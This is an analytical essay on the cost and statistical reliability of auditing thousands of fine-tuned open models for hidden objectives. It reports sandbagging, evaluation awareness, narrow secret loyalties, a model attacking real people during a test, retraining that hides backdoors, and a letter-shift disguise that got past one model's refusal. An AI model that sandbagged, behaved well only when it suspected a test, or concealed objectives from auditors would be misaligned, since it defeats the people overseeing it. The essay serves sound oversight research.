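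A program could easily do the sorting that Bowman relied on, then pass the 50 worst transcripts to a second agent told to look for deliberate sabotage and not to average across transcripts. A current model might do this well, since the agent in the game had already judged the individual transcripts correctly. It is harder to decide whether a strange conversation is a sign of intent or just the result of bad fine-tuning. Noisy derivatives produce many such conversations, and each one takes time for a person or an agent to review.

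Sorting by score would also fail for a model that only sandbags, because each piece of poor work could pass for an honest mistake. The auditor would need to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do effectively. Although averages hide occasional outrageous sabotage, they may be the only evidence that a model always performs slightly below its ability.

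### The bill for two million models

Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days to collect its first million models and 335 days to collect the second, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). It has since passed three million. Two million is still a convenient number for estimating audit costs, because the current total includes many image and speech models that an agent cannot interview, and copies of models in different file formats.

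At $1 per audit, auditing two million models once would cost $2 million. Running ten pooled audits and a final one for each model would cost at least $22 million. A large AI company could afford either. Audits can run in parallel, so if each takes five minutes and 1,000 run at a time, auditing every model once would take about a week.

At 24 minutes per model, human review would take 800,000 hours, or 400 working years of 2,000 hours each. If a qualified reviewer costs $100 an hour, the review would cost $80 million. It would cost less than the $1-per-model audit only if the reviewer earned under $2.50 an hour.

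These totals depend on several assumptions, most of which make the job look easier than it is.

- Every model gets the same short audit. At the prices above, writing 23 million tokens for each of two million models would cost between about $200 million and $2.3 billion. Anthropic's type of audit is therefore not yet cheap enough to use on everything.
- The agent can read the training data. It often can't. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025. In the fine-tuning experiment, an agent that could question the models but had neither the data nor the benchmark detected almost nothing.
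- Downloading, storing and running two million models adds little to the bill. This is plausible for small models and adapters but not for the largest ones.
- Reviewers work as fast as Bowman. He had done this job many times, and he knew what sort of misbehaviour to look for. A reviewer who has to consider every possible fault, and explain the ones they find, would probably need longer.
- Each model needs only one audit. In practice, an auditor might want to repeat the audits whenever a better method came along.

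The total is too high because it assumes that a person must review every model. A company could send reviewers only the models that the agent flags, and their workload would then depend largely on the number of false alarms. In the saboteur game, though, sending Bowman only the models flagged in the agent's own report would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

Human review would also have to continue beyond the first 400 working years, because new models keep arriving. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, or about 2,500 a day. Auditing these new models would cost $2,500 a day with single audits and at least $27,500 a day with pooled ones. Reviewing them would take 1,000 hours a day, full-time work for more than 180 people.

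### Auditing only the models that people download

Most of these models have hardly any users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's summer report, says that 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. New models cannot explain the difference, because the share would have risen only to about 60 per cent even if every model added in 2026 had gone unused. Hugging Face must have counted differently in the two reports, but in both, a small minority of models get nearly all the use.

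Downloads are even more concentrated among the most popular models. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4 per cent of the group's downloads, and the top 500 had 79.1 per cent.

An auditor who starts with the most popular models has a much smaller job. The table uses the same prices and 24 minutes of review as before.

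| Models to audit | Number | Single audits | Pooled audits (minimum) | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two million public models | 2,000,000 | $2 million | $22 million | 800,000 hours (400 working years) |
| All Qwen derivatives, by Hugging Face's count | 170,000 | $170,000 | $1.87 million | 68,000 hours (34 working years) |
| The 1.5% of models with 99.2% of downloads | 44,400 | $44,400 | $488,400 | 17,760 hours (about 9 working years) |
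| The 500 most downloaded | 500 | $500 | $5,500 | 200 hours (5 weeks) |
| The 200 most downloaded | 200 | $200 | $2,200 | 80 hours (2 weeks) |

A team of nine people could therefore review the models behind 99.2 per cent of downloads in a year. One person could review the top 500 in just over a month. For so few models, an auditor could also run something closer to Anthropic's full procedure. At the rough estimate of $100 to $1,150 each, 500 large audits would cost $50,000 to $575,000.

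Download counts are a poor guide to risk. They record requests for files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains, so one automated program that fetches a model every day can look like hundreds of users. A company can also download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers.

Many of the most popular models also don't need an alignment audit. The most downloaded model in Friedman's list, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accounts for 9.1 per cent of the group's downloads. It is an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. It can't hold a conversation or carry out a task, so an auditing agent can't interview it. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads among repositories that state their size. An auditor would do better to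 set aside embedding models and other simple tools before ranking the rest.

A ranking by downloads also favours old models. theCUBE Research compared the 25 most downloaded repositories of 2026 with the 25 that users liked most, and found only one model on both lists. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after its release and lasts about six weeks on average. If an auditor waits until a derivative has enough downloads to qualify for an audit, many of its users may already have stopped using it. An automated audit that uses little compute could run on the day of upload to avoid that delay, and people could review the model later if it becomes popular.

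### Which part of the cost has fallen

The cost of questioning a model and searching its answers has fallen the most. In Anthropic's first auditing game, people spent hours or days on this work. An agent can now do a basic version in a few minutes for about a dollar, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling.

Human time per model has fallen much less. The quickest person in that first game needed 90 minutes to find the decisive data, and Bowman needed at most 24 minutes to classify each model with an agent's help. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but these times suggest a reduction of perhaps three-quarters. Most of it came from having an agent collect the evidence, which Bowman still had to interpret.

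Cheaper tokens therefore can't reduce the total below the cost of human review. At $100 an hour, 24 minutes of review costs $40, so an audit that uses $1 of tokens costs $41. If token prices fell by another 83 per cent, the total would drop to $40.17, a saving of 2 per cent. A pooled audit would drop from $51 to about $42. The saving would be larger for an audit with thousands of sessions, where tokens can cost more than the reviewer, but nobody could yet afford to run an audit that large on every derivative.

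An auditor could audit every derivative for a few dollars each only by accepting the agent's verdict on nearly all of them without human review. The value of the audits would then depend on how often the agent is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes on many related models.

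## False alarms and repeated misses when thousands of models are audited

The value of an agent's unreviewed verdicts depends partly on how many of the audited models are harmful. Suppose a company audits 100,000 derivatives, 100 of them harmful, with the agent that Egler and colleagues built for fine-tuning services. With all its tools, that agent detected 56.2 per cent of harmful models at a 1 per cent false positive rate. At those rates, it would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful models and miss 44. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless models, so only about 5 per cent of its 1,055 flags would be correct.

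Most of the flags are wrong because there are 999 harmless models for every affected one. Doctors face the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease, because even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

### How the base rate and the threshold change the result

The base rate, b, is the share of models that are affected. If d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

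share of flags that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 models, with the same agent and threshold throughout.

| Affected models | Caught | Missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,620 | 4,380 | 900 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

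In the experiment, eight of the 13 models were harmful, and at this threshold the agent raised about 90 correct flags and one false one. If only one model in 1,000 were harmful, 19 out of 20 of the same agent's flags would be false.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it may appear. In the main example, the agent clears 98,945 models, and 44 of them are affected. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a given model is affected by a little more than half, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,260.

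Whether a company can tolerate this many false alarms depends on how it responds to a flag. If it blocks every flagged model automatically, it will turn away about 18 harmless customers for each harmful one. If a person checks each flag in 24 minutes, as in Anthropic's saboteur game, the 1,055 flags take 422 hours. Checking all 100,000 models would take 40,000 hours, so the agent saves about 99 per cent of the review time even though most of its flags are wrong.

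The company can also change the threshold, but it has few useful options with this agent. The 1 per cent false positive rate comes from flagging every model that scores 9 or 10. If the company lowers the threshold until the false positive rate is 5 per cent, the detection rate rises only to 60.1 per cent. That catches four more affected models and flags about 4,000 more harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10 catches only six of the 100 affected models.

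Egler and colleagues published an extract from one audit report for each of the 13 models, and no score threshold separates the harmful models from the benign ones in these reports. Six of the eight harmful models scored 9, the one trained on insecure code scored 8, and the one with a misaligned teacher scored 6. The benign models scored 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6. A threshold low enough to catch all the harmful models would also flag the two benign models that scored 6, one trained on protein data and the other on insecure code for teaching.

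At a detection rate of 56.2 per cent, half the flags in the main example would be correct if the false positive rate were 0.056 per cent, or about one false alarm in every 1,800 harmless models.

### How uncertain the false positive rate is

The experiment was far too small to measure a rate that low. Its false-alarm rate of 1 per cent comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and many different true rates could have produced that result.

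The simplest case is an agent that raises no false alarm in 100 audits. If its true false positive rate is f and the audits are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The rule of three puts the upper limit on an event's true rate at roughly 3 ÷ n after n trials without the event. An auditing agent that makes no errors in 100 audits could therefore still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent.

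With one false alarm in 100 audits, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05 per cent and an upper limit of 4.7 per cent for the true false-alarm rate. The agent in the main example might therefore flag anywhere from about 50 to about 4,650 harmless models, and the share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from 1 per cent to a half. The true rate is more likely to be above the measured 1 per cent than these limits suggest, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same audits.

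These limits are also calculated as if the 100 audits were independent, but the researchers audited only five benign models, 20 times each. Repeated audits of one model show how much the agent's verdict on that model varies, but reveal much less about how the agent will judge a different model.

In the extreme case, the agent gives the same verdict every time it audits a particular model, so 20 audits are worth no more than one. Let q be the share of harmless models that such an agent would flag. If it flagged none of the five, the upper limit is:

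(1 − q)⁵ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

An agent that flags 45 per cent of all harmless models could therefore still produce five clean results. The 45 per cent figure also assumes that the five models are a random sample of harmless derivatives, but the researchers deliberately included difficult cases.

The real agent lies somewhere between these extremes. Its verdicts do vary, because it flagged one benign model in one audit and cleared the same model in the other 19. But its scores also depend on lasting features of a model, such as a subject that makes the training data look suspicious. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which they interview several people from each household:

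effective number of audits = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of audits, m is the number per model, and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same model. With 100 audits and 20 per model, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of audits to about 34. If none of the audits raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 8 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is between nine and ten, and the rate could be as high as about 27 per cent.

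An unmodified model can cause false alarms that persist when the audit is repeated. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the parent of AuditBench's targets, falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related matters. In one of those answers, it claimed to have a hidden objective. An auditor that accepts such confessions will flag this model every time, and may flag its descendants for the same reason.

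The saboteur game provides even less evidence about false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and the human auditor flagged neither. By the same calculation, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78 per cent. The auditor also caught all three saboteurs, which shows that the procedure can work but is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

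To show that the false positive rate is below 0.056 per cent, researchers would need to audit about 5,300 different harmless models without a single false alarm. At $1 each, the audits would cost $5,300. Making the models would cost about $636,000 at the average of $120 that Egler and colleagues paid per fine-tune, though small adapters would be cheaper. Researchers would also have to verify that the models were harmless.

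Without a better measurement of the false positive rate, auditors cannot reliably estimate even how many models are affected from the number of flags. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate is enough to hide the affected models completely. In the main example, 1,055 flags correspond to 100 affected models if the false positive rate is exactly 1 per cent. If it is 0.9 per cent, they correspond to about 280. If it is 1.1 per cent, the expected false alarms alone exceed the number of flags.

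### Auditing one model several times

Cheap audits make it easy to try again. If each audit of an affected model has a chance p of detecting the problem, and the audits miss independently, the chance that at least one of k audits succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each audit independently has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the problem, two audits will detect it 75 per cent of the time and ten will detect it 99.9 per cent of the time.

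If the agent instead always finds half of the affected models and never finds the other half, its average detection rate is again 50 per cent, but auditing each model ten times finds no more than auditing it once. An average from single audits therefore cannot show how much repetition will help. For a given average, repetition helps most when all affected models are equally hard to audit, and less as the differences between them grow.

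AuditBench's targets lie between these two cases. The table shows what ten independent audits would achieve, based on the success rates of Sheshadri and colleagues' agent when it could only chat.

| Planted behaviour | One audit | Ten independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 94% (60 of 64) | over 99.9% |
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 27% (17 of 64) | 95% |
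| Opposes AI regulation (document model with SFT) | 6% (1 of 16) | 48% |
| Average of the three | 42% | 81% |

Ten audits find 81 per cent of the targets. If every target had the average detection rate of 42 per cent, ten audits would find 99.6 per cent. Because the actual rates vary widely, ten audits miss about 45 times as many targets as they would if the rates were equal.

Even 81 per cent may be too high. The 17 successes with the flattering behaviour came from 64 audits of four models. If the agent detected the behaviour in one model all 16 times, in another once and in the other two never, ten more audits of each would detect it in only about 37 per cent of such models, compared with 95 per cent if all four were equally easy to detect. The estimate for opposition to AI regulation is also uncertain. One success in 16 is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 26 per cent, so the chance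 that at least one of ten audits succeeds could be anywhere from 3 to 95 per cent.

The misses repeat because the agent tends to have the same kind of conversation each time. In their March summary, Sheshadri and colleagues noted that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out behaviours such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. If the agent misses a behaviour because it never raises the subject, a fresh copy with the same instructions will probably miss it too.

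Changing the tool can help much more than repeating the audit. With scaffolded text completion, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 audits. At the rate in the table, the agent would need about 43 independent chat-only audits to have the same chance of finding it as in one audit with that tool.

An overall success rate can hide repeated failures on the same model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, researchers ran Anthropic's evaluation agent, which builds a test for a behaviour specified in advance, five times on each of ten models. Its 88 per cent success rate means 44 successes and six failures, and a few behaviours accounted for most of the failures. Running the agent again would usually solve the problem if the failures were spread out, with two on each of three models. If the agent had failed all five times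 on one model, there would be little reason to expect a sixth attempt to succeed.

Repeating an audit also gives the agent more chances to raise a false alarm. If each audit has an independent 1 per cent false positive rate and the company flags a model when any of ten audits does, the combined false positive rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The company could instead require several audits to agree. This works well if the errors are independent, because several audits will flag an affected model but will seldom flag the same harmless one.

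Egler and colleagues' results can be used to check whether repeated audits err independently. A single agent with training data and questions detected 40.4 per cent of harmful models at a 5 per cent false positive rate. If ten such audits erred independently, requiring three flags would detect about 84 per cent of harmful models at a 1.2 per cent false positive rate. Their super-agent, which drew on ten audits with the same tools, detected only 50.7 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

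The comparison is imperfect because the super-agent did not count votes. It was instructed to gather more evidence if the ten audits disagreed. It may have thrown away good evidence, and Egler and colleagues warned that pooling could amplify poor reasoning. But much of the gap most likely arose because the ten audits often missed the same models. The super-agent's detection rate of about one-half is consistent with always catching four of the eight attacks and never catching the other four, though other combinations would give the same rate.

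### Using a cheap audit to choose models for an expensive one

A company that cannot afford a thorough audit of every derivative can use a cheap one to choose which models get the thorough audit. Medical screening often works this way, with a quick test for everyone and a more expensive examination for those who test positive.

Suppose the company gives all 100,000 models the basic $1 audit, which has access to the training data and can question both models, and sets the threshold at a 5 per cent false positive rate. The audit flags 40 of the 100 affected models and 4,995 harmless ones. The company then spends $51 per flagged model on a pooled audit and 24 minutes of human review. If this second audit detects 90 per cent of the affected models it receives, the two plans compare as follows.

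| Plan | Cost | Affected models found | Affected models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic audit of all, then thorough audit of flagged models | $357,000 | 36 | 64 |
| Thorough audit of all | $5.1 million | 90 | 10 |

Screening costs 7 per cent as much and finds 40 per cent as many affected models, which is a good bargain for a company with a fixed budget. But the overall detection rate is the product of the rates at the two stages, so it can't be higher than the rate at the first. Even a perfect second audit would only raise the number found from 36 to 40, because the other 60 affected models never reach it.

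For this reason, the first audit should flag models more readily than an audit whose verdict is final. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the basic audit would send only 20 affected models on to the thorough audit. Allowing a 5 per cent rate doubles that number and adds about 200 thorough audits, or $10,000, for each extra affected model. The agent with all the tools gains much less from the same change, which would add about 1,000 thorough audits, or $52,000, for each extra affected model.

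The second audit can remove false alarms if it makes different errors from the first. If it uses the same tools, it may find the same evidence and reach the same verdict. For example, Egler and colleagues' agent disguised a request for ways to destroy property by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The parent model decoded the request and refused it, but a benign derivative trained to follow instructions supplied a list. Another agent could easily reproduce this result, and someone would still have to decide whether the weakness is serious enough to block the model.

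The company will not learn how many affected models the first audit missed unless it also gives the thorough audit to some of the models that passed. Manufacturers similarly use acceptance sampling, inspecting a random sample from a batch and using the number of defects to decide whether to accept the whole batch. A modest sample can show that a batch does not have many defects, but it is likely to miss a few rare ones.

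In this example, the first audit clears about 95,000 models, of which 60 are affected. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no affected model 53 per cent of the time. The company would have to sample about 4,800 models, almost as many as the first audit flagged, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected model. Auditing that sample thoroughly would cost another $245,000 and would reveal only the misses that the thorough audit can detect.

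## Which hidden objectives cheap audits leave undetected

An audit removes the models whose hidden objectives are easiest to detect, so the hidden objectives that remain are not typical of those present before the audit. Suppose a company audits 100,000 derivatives and withdraws every model in which the audit detects a hidden objective. Of these derivatives, 1 per cent have a hidden objective that the audit detects 90 per cent of the time, and another 1 per cent have one that it detects only 10 per cent of the time.

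| Hidden objective | Before the audits | Detected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Hard to find | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The audits reduce the share of affected models from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent, and leave fewer cases of both kinds, easy and hard. They remove a larger share of the easy cases, so hard cases rise from half of the affected models to nine-tenths of those that remain.

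Repeating the audit on the models that passed would cost almost as much as the first round. At the same detection rates, it would find 180 cases, 90 easy and 90 hard, compared with 1,000 in the first round. It would find even fewer hard cases if the agent tends to miss the same ones again.

How much harm the audits prevent depends on how much damage the hard-to-detect objectives do compared with the easy ones. If a hard case and an easy case do equal damage, the audits cut the total by half. If a hard case does ten times as much, they cut it by only 17 per cent. Such a large difference is plausible when someone planted and concealed the hard objectives on purpose, since people seldom go to that trouble over something trivial.

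A clean result can also lead customers to trust a model more and use it more. If they use the models that passed 12 per cent more for sensitive work, the hard cases will do slightly more damage than before the audits, though total damage would still be lower. If hard and easy cases do equal damage, customers would have to double their use to cancel that reduction, but if a hard case does ten times as much damage, about 21 per cent more use would be enough.

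The two detection rates are invented, but real rates differ as widely. When AuditBench's agent could only chat with the model it was auditing, it found one planted behaviour in 94 per cent of audits and another in 6 per cent.

### Behaviour confined to rare contexts

If a derivative model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, it will misbehave about 100 times in a million conversations. An auditor who holds 20 ordinary conversations with it has a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 2,300 conversations, the number of sessions in Anthropic's internal audit, the chance is about 21 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 conversations.

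Auditors choose their conversations deliberately, but they still have to guess the context in which a hidden objective shows, so more conversations help only if they cover more contexts. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits, including those using Petri, rarely detected models that secretly favoured one person's interests in narrow circumstances.

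Some contexts are hard to reproduce even when the auditor thinks of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. The longer a model works, the more opportunities it has to take an unwanted action, and a 24-turn audit gives it very few.

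A model might also wait for a good opportunity to misbehave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of AI research and found no sabotage, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. To test for this, an auditor would have to convince the model that nobody could stop it, which is harder than giving it a chance to misbehave.

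### Behaviour too subtle to judge from one transcript

Some misbehaviour looks harmless in any single conversation. In one experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), GPT-4.1 had to arrange travel for conference visitors and had secret instructions to book flights only on American Airlines, although these were far more expensive. A reader who sees one such booking may conclude that the model is bad at comparing prices.

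The researchers had another copy of GPT-4.1 read each transcript and rate how suspicious it was. Across four tasks of this kind, its ratings were almost useless for telling which models had a secret objective. This shows that a model can complete a long task for a hidden purpose and leave a transcript that looks normal to another model. It does not show how monitors perform in general, because the researchers chose tasks that were hard to judge.

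An auditor can detect a subtle bias by counting choices over many conversations. Suppose the parent model picks a certain airline 30 per cent of the time and the derivative picks it 40 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 350 choices from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the derivative instead picks the airline 33 per cent of the time, the auditor needs about 3,750 choices from each.

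Short answers take little compute, so an auditor may be able to collect thousands of them. But the auditor has to know to count airlines. An agent that compares 100 different things at the usual 5 per cent significance level will find about five differences by chance, and fine-tuning will cause other differences that are real but harmless. A bias that does serious damage across a million users can therefore look no more important than an increase in bullet points.

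### Deliberate underperformance

A sandbagging model hides what it can do, which matters because companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards they need. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The team could question the models, read their test transcripts and examine their internal activations.

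After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Its report said the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger it had missed.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar because Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer. It also cleared one of the harmless models, but it became less sure about the other sandbagger. It ended with two of five correct, compared with the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

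The two sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked genuine. The organisers gave the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning, to cause false alarms. The team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, as a cheap auditing agent does, and spent 48 person-hours per model. At $100 an hour, that is $4,800 per model, 120 times the cost of the 24 minutes of review in Anthropic's saboteur game.

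In further work after the game, training on one correct demonstration from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. The training must use examples from the test itself, since training on other tasks did not work. It also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and a company that only wants to know what a derivative can do may not need to detect it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which the organisers trained directly to underperform, may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

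An auditor of a derivative often knows the parent model, and can run the same tests on both and investigate any large drop. The rules barred this team from working out which models the five came from, to prevent that comparison. But honest fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Two of the harmless models lost around ten percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, and the organisers left that test out of the game for those two because they could not rule out sandbagging.

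### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness could make almost any hidden objective hard to detect, because a model that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. In 96 per cent of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the testing.

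A model can suspect that it may be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did, and found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

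A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly reduce what an audit detects. Suppose a derivative misbehaves in a tenth of conversations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of audit conversations, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 per cent of them. An audit of 2,300 conversations would still contain about nine examples, but an audit of 20 would have only an 8 per cent chance of containing any.

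In the best comparison of tests with real use, however, all six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real programming work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied these models at OpenAI and reported the results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases. They also did so, wrongly, in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use.

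The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

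An audit can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The results still offer little reassurance about hidden objectives, because these were ordinary models that misunderstood a test, and a model with a hidden objective would benefit from understanding it correctly. The study also covers only six models, and its test cases are only roughly comparable to real cases.

OpenAI notes that models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use, which supports audits that compare models. If a parent and its derivative misread a test in the same way, the comparison between them may still be sound. The comparison will mislead if fine-tuning has changed how readily the derivative recognises a test or how it interprets the test's subject.

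Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that when researchers re-created the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment regardless of whether the model says it is in a simulation.

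Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a growing problem as models improve. OpenAI found that during training meant to improve their abilities, o3 and later models reasoned increasingly about how a task was graded or monitored. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Most derivatives on public sites are much smaller than these models and probably worse at recognising a test, so evaluation awareness may be less of an obstacle to auditing them.

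### How retraining can weaken a passing result

So far, the company in the example has withdrawn every model that failed its audit. In practice, developers usually retrain a derivative that fails and submit it again. Retraining may remove the hidden objective, or only the signs of it that the audit detected.

In the opening example, 1,000 affected models failed. Suppose their developers retrain them until they pass, and each round of retraining removes the objective in 80 per cent of cases and makes it hard to find in the other 20 per cent. About 184 would eventually pass with their objective intact, bringing the number of affected models in use from 1,000 to 1,184. If retraining never removed the objective and always hid it, all 2,000 affected models would eventually pass. The audits would then have made the situation worse, because the number of hard cases would have risen from 1,000 to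 1,900.

Chance alone can have a similar effect. If an audit detects an objective 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a developer who submits the same model ten times has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once. A company can prevent this by recording every attempt and treating a pass on the tenth try as weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

There is good evidence that retraining can remove real faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks measure. Anthropic reports that the agents improved the benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also improved results on Petri and on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and worked on models up to 4.7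 times larger. The improvement should not have carried over so well if the training had only taught the models to pass particular tests.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also presents an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to one type of jailbreak. Such agents could make repair as cheap as auditing, which would help developers but would also make it easy to retrain a model repeatedly until it passes an audit.

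After its long-running model failed in unexpected ways, OpenAI turned the incidents into tests and improved the model's performance on them. OpenAI reports that, as a result, the model behaved more safely once it was back in use. That is more convincing than a higher score on another test, although OpenAI also added monitoring and improved the model's memory for instructions, which may explain some of the improvement.

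Other experiments show that retraining can hide a fault. AuditBench's models confessed far less after training against confession, but they kept their planted behaviours. Lamerton and Roger also cite an earlier finding by Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training, which trains a model on the inputs that made it misbehave, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

The difference may lie in what the developer trains against. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study trained against the faults themselves, across many examples, and nobody had taught their models to conceal anything. AuditBench trained against confessions, which are only a sign of a fault. A developer who responds to a failed audit by correcting the behaviour in many situations will probably do some good, but training the model to give better answers to the auditor's questions may leave the hidden objective in place.

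None of these experiments involved repeatedly retraining a model with a concealed objective until it passed an auditing agent's tests, so they do not show how large the effect would be. An audit company can reduce the risk by keeping some of its tests secret and never telling developers how their models did on them. If a model improves only on the tests its developer knows about, it has probably learned those tests.

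### How far better audits could shrink the hard class

How hard a hidden objective is to find depends on the audit. AuditBench's agent found one objective in 6 per cent of audits by chatting with the target, but that objective was easy to find with another tool. A stronger auditor than the benchmark's small model should find more. Target models will also improve, and OpenAI expects that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. But old or small derivatives will not get any better at hiding things, and an auditor can use the newest model available to examine them.

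To cover rare contexts, a company can use records of real conversations instead of having an agent invent them. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations, has a new model continue them, and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* tested this method on 13 kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by more than half between models. The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13, while deliberately challenging prompts did so in seven, barely better than guessing.

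A company that hosts thousands of derivatives could run the same recorded conversations through all of them. An outside auditor rarely has such records, and the method cannot show what a model will do in situations the conversations don't include. OpenAI also warns that when another model simulates tool results, inconsistencies in them can reveal to the model being audited that it is in a test.

Checking the training data can find a behaviour that is hidden in the finished model. In Lamerton and Roger's study, a language model that read samples of the training data could pick out the harmful examples, although it became less precise as their share of the data fell. Auditors using this method don't have to guess the right context, because the data contain it. The method doesn't help when the data are missing or the objective came from an earlier model.

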